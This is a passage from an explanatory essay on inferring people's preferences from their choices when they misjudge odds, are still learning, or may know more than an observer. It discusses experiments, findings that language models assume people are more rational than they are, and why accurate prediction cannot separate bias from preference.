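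No observer will ever have that much data, so they also provide two methods that work with a limited set of observations. One tests whether a proposed utility function roughly fits the observations, and the other finds a function that does. The second method's guarantee requires 16 times as many demonstrations when the permitted error is halved.

The result also depends on the person having no other bias. If Ruth gives a 40% chance a weight of 0.37, as the median CPT parameters imply, her indifference means that U(20) is 38.9. An observer who assumes that she uses the true odds will infer that U(20) is 42 and attribute part of her probability weighting to her taste for points.

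Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to learn the reward and the utility function U together. A person's single choice depends only on U(reward), so a large reward with a strongly curved U can produce exactly the same choice as a smaller reward with a straighter U. Choices without risk don't separate the two either, because they show that she prefers 105 points to 20, but not by how much.

### People who are still learning

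A person may act against her own interests because she does not yet know what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before she discovers that she enjoys thrillers most. A recommendation system has data on what she watches, but not on how much she enjoys it.

They consider two assumptions about how she learns. Under one, her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. Computer scientists call someone like this a no-regret learner. An observer can then find out what she likes best simply by assuming it's whatever she chose last time. Someone who followed this rule would lose, over the whole period, at most about one choice's worth more than she did.

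However, the observer can't learn how much she likes anything. Suppose thrillers are worth 10 to her, and comedies either 9 or 1. She could make the same choices in both cases, settling on thrillers after a month. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of inferring the size of a no-regret learner's rewards, there is some learner for whom the error never shrinks to zero.

Under their other assumption, she still makes random errors after she has learned. She chooses by the noisy rational formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values. An observer can infer from her remaining errors how much more she enjoys thrillers than comedies, just as a noisily rational builder's choices show how much she values a prize. The observer can use the overall share of each choice, because her early experiments count for less as the record grows. The observer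 must also know β, as well as the sum of all the rewards, because the shares show only the differences between them.

Both assumptions require her to get better at pursuing what she wants. They fit the film-watcher, and they would fit the student if her estimates improved with every paper. But if her papers are still two weeks late after ten years, an observer who relies on these assumptions will conclude that she likes being late.

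### When a bold choice looks like knowledge

In the cases so far, the observer and the person agree about the odds, or the observer knows how the person misjudges them. But someone who takes a gamble that looks bad may know something the observer doesn't. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *You must know something I don't*, tested whether people draw this conclusion.

In the first experiment, 120 people online made 14 bets each. For each bet, they could take a box that contained 3 tokens or pick one of between 2 and 80 other boxes, only one of which contained 4 tokens. Two groups first saw the choice of an earlier gambler, who always picked one of the risky boxes. The experimenters told one group that he knew what was in the boxes and the other that he was just betting. A control group chose before seeing his choice.

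The control group picked the gambler's box in 3.9% of bets. In the other two groups, people copied him in 34.4% of bets when the number of boxes rose from round to round and 31.4% when it fell. With 80 boxes, copying him makes money on average only if the chance that he knows is above about 75%, so these people either trusted him a lot or did not work out the odds.

In a second experiment, the gambler switched to the safe box partway through, and over 95% of people's later bets were safe too. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger conclude that his switch made people doubt that he had ever known anything. People would also have switched if they were just copying him. But in both experiments, people who took risks mostly chose the same risky box as he did and seldom a different one, so he did not simply make them more willing to take risks in general.

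The evidence that bolder bets suggest more knowledge is weaker. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger report that copying beyond chance rose steadily as the number of boxes increased, but not when it decreased. Their measure subtracts the share of people who would pick the same box by chance, which is 50% with two boxes and about 1% with 80. It would therefore rise in the group that saw more boxes each round even if the same share of people copied the bettor every time. People's ratings of how likely he was to know did not differ between the groups.

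The experiments show that many people will bet money that a stranger who looks reckless has a reason. A robot could use the same idea when someone builds the unstable tower despite terrible odds, since she may have noticed that one of the cups is heavier. The idea also applies to cautious people. If Ruth thinks the unstable tower stands less than 19% of the time, the stable one has the higher expected reward by her estimate, so choosing it is not evidence of a bias or a preference for certainty.

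As with the closed noodle shop, seeing the facts should correct a false belief. If Ruth watches the tower stand 20 times in 100 attempts and still refuses to build it, a mistaken belief about the odds is a poor explanation for her refusal.

### Prediction from thousands of gambles

A researcher who only wants to predict people's choices can avoid most of these difficulties by collecting many examples. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and others published choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, and each person answered it five times. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that fairly simple machine-learning models can capture these choices, and that a language model trained further on the same data did about as well.

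Such a model takes the prizes and probabilities as inputs, and training adjusts it until its predicted shares match the real ones. It can predict that most people will take the worse option, so the one-half bound on the noisy rational model doesn't apply to it. It can also learn biases that have no name, along with the conditions in which they grow or disappear.

Language models without this special training do worse. Liu and colleagues asked several models from 2024 to predict what people chose in 9,831 of the problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices.

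The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. GPT-4o had to pick one option for each problem, as the expected-value rule does, whereas the human data are the shares of choices each option received. Those shares can't match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly, even if most people always follow it. But when the researchers asked the models for shares, the correlation with expected value fell only slightly.

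Step-by-step reasoning made the models' predictions more rational but not much more accurate. It raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also increased the average squared error. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

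Liu and colleagues then tested reward inference. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both rankings were close to the one implied by a model of a noisy rational chooser.

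Language models therefore seem to overestimate how rational people are, as human observers do. This could distort a model's judgments about what people want or which of their choices reflect a bias. Human reviewers may approve these mistaken judgments because they make the same mistake themselves.

The models in these tests are two years old, and newer ones may predict people better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models, across versions and sizes, on experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers. In tasks about beliefs, the large advanced models often gave rational answers. However, the experiments tested the models' own decisions, not their predictions of human decisions. A model that makes human-like choices could still predict that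 people will be rational, as people themselves do.

### Why good prediction does not separate bias from preference

Even a model that predicted every choice perfectly would leave the most important question open. Consider two tower-builders who both choose with β = 1:

- Nora treats a 20% chance as if it were 18%. She wants only points, so the unstable tower seems to be worth 0.18 × 105 = 18.9 to her.
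- Olga judges the odds correctly but can't bear the suspense, which costs her 2% of the prize whenever an unstable tower goes up. The tower is worth 0.2 × 105 − 0.02 × 105 = 18.9 to her.

Nora and Olga each build the stable tower 75% of the time. If the prize changes, their choices change in the same way. If Nora's misjudgment varies with the odds, Olga's suspense can vary to match. A network trained on a million of their choices would predict both women's choices equally well, without revealing any difference between them.

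A robot that builds for them needs to know which explanation applies to each. It should build the unstable tower for Nora, who gains a point on average from it, and the stable one for Olga, who would lose 1.1 points with the unstable one. But each choice is equally probable under misjudgment and suspense, so if the robot starts by giving the two explanations equal probabilities, Bayes' rule keeps them equal after any number of choices.

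The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that scientists can accept this situation, because if two theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one is right. With Nora and Olga it matters a great deal, since the robot uses its theory to decide what to do for them.

A model that predicts people's choices better can be worse at inferring what they want, as happened with people teaching a robot, so a designer who compares models by their predictions may pick the wrong one. The experiment by Shah and colleagues contains a starker case. They moved the walls in each grid, kept the rewards, and had each learner predict where the optimal person would go. The learner without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of her moves, more than any other learner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner predicted only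 25.7% of her moves, partly because many squares have several equally good moves, but its inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the best possible score.

An experimenter could try to tell Nora from Olga by showing them a long record of how often the tower stands. Nora should then correct her estimate and build the unstable tower more often, while Olga has nothing to correct. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies, because a third woman might feel suspense that disappears when she sees a long record. Most people would dismiss that possibility as far-fetched, but they would be making a normative assumption.

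The same applies to asking people what they want. If the student explains that she meant to submit on time, and asks for an earlier reminder next month, her words are more behaviour, and some planner would produce them even if she wanted to miss the deadline. A machine that relies on her explanation assumes that people's considered statements are usually a fair guide to what they want. Her behaviour can't prove this assumption, but it is more plausible than those needed to conclude that she wanted to miss the deadline.
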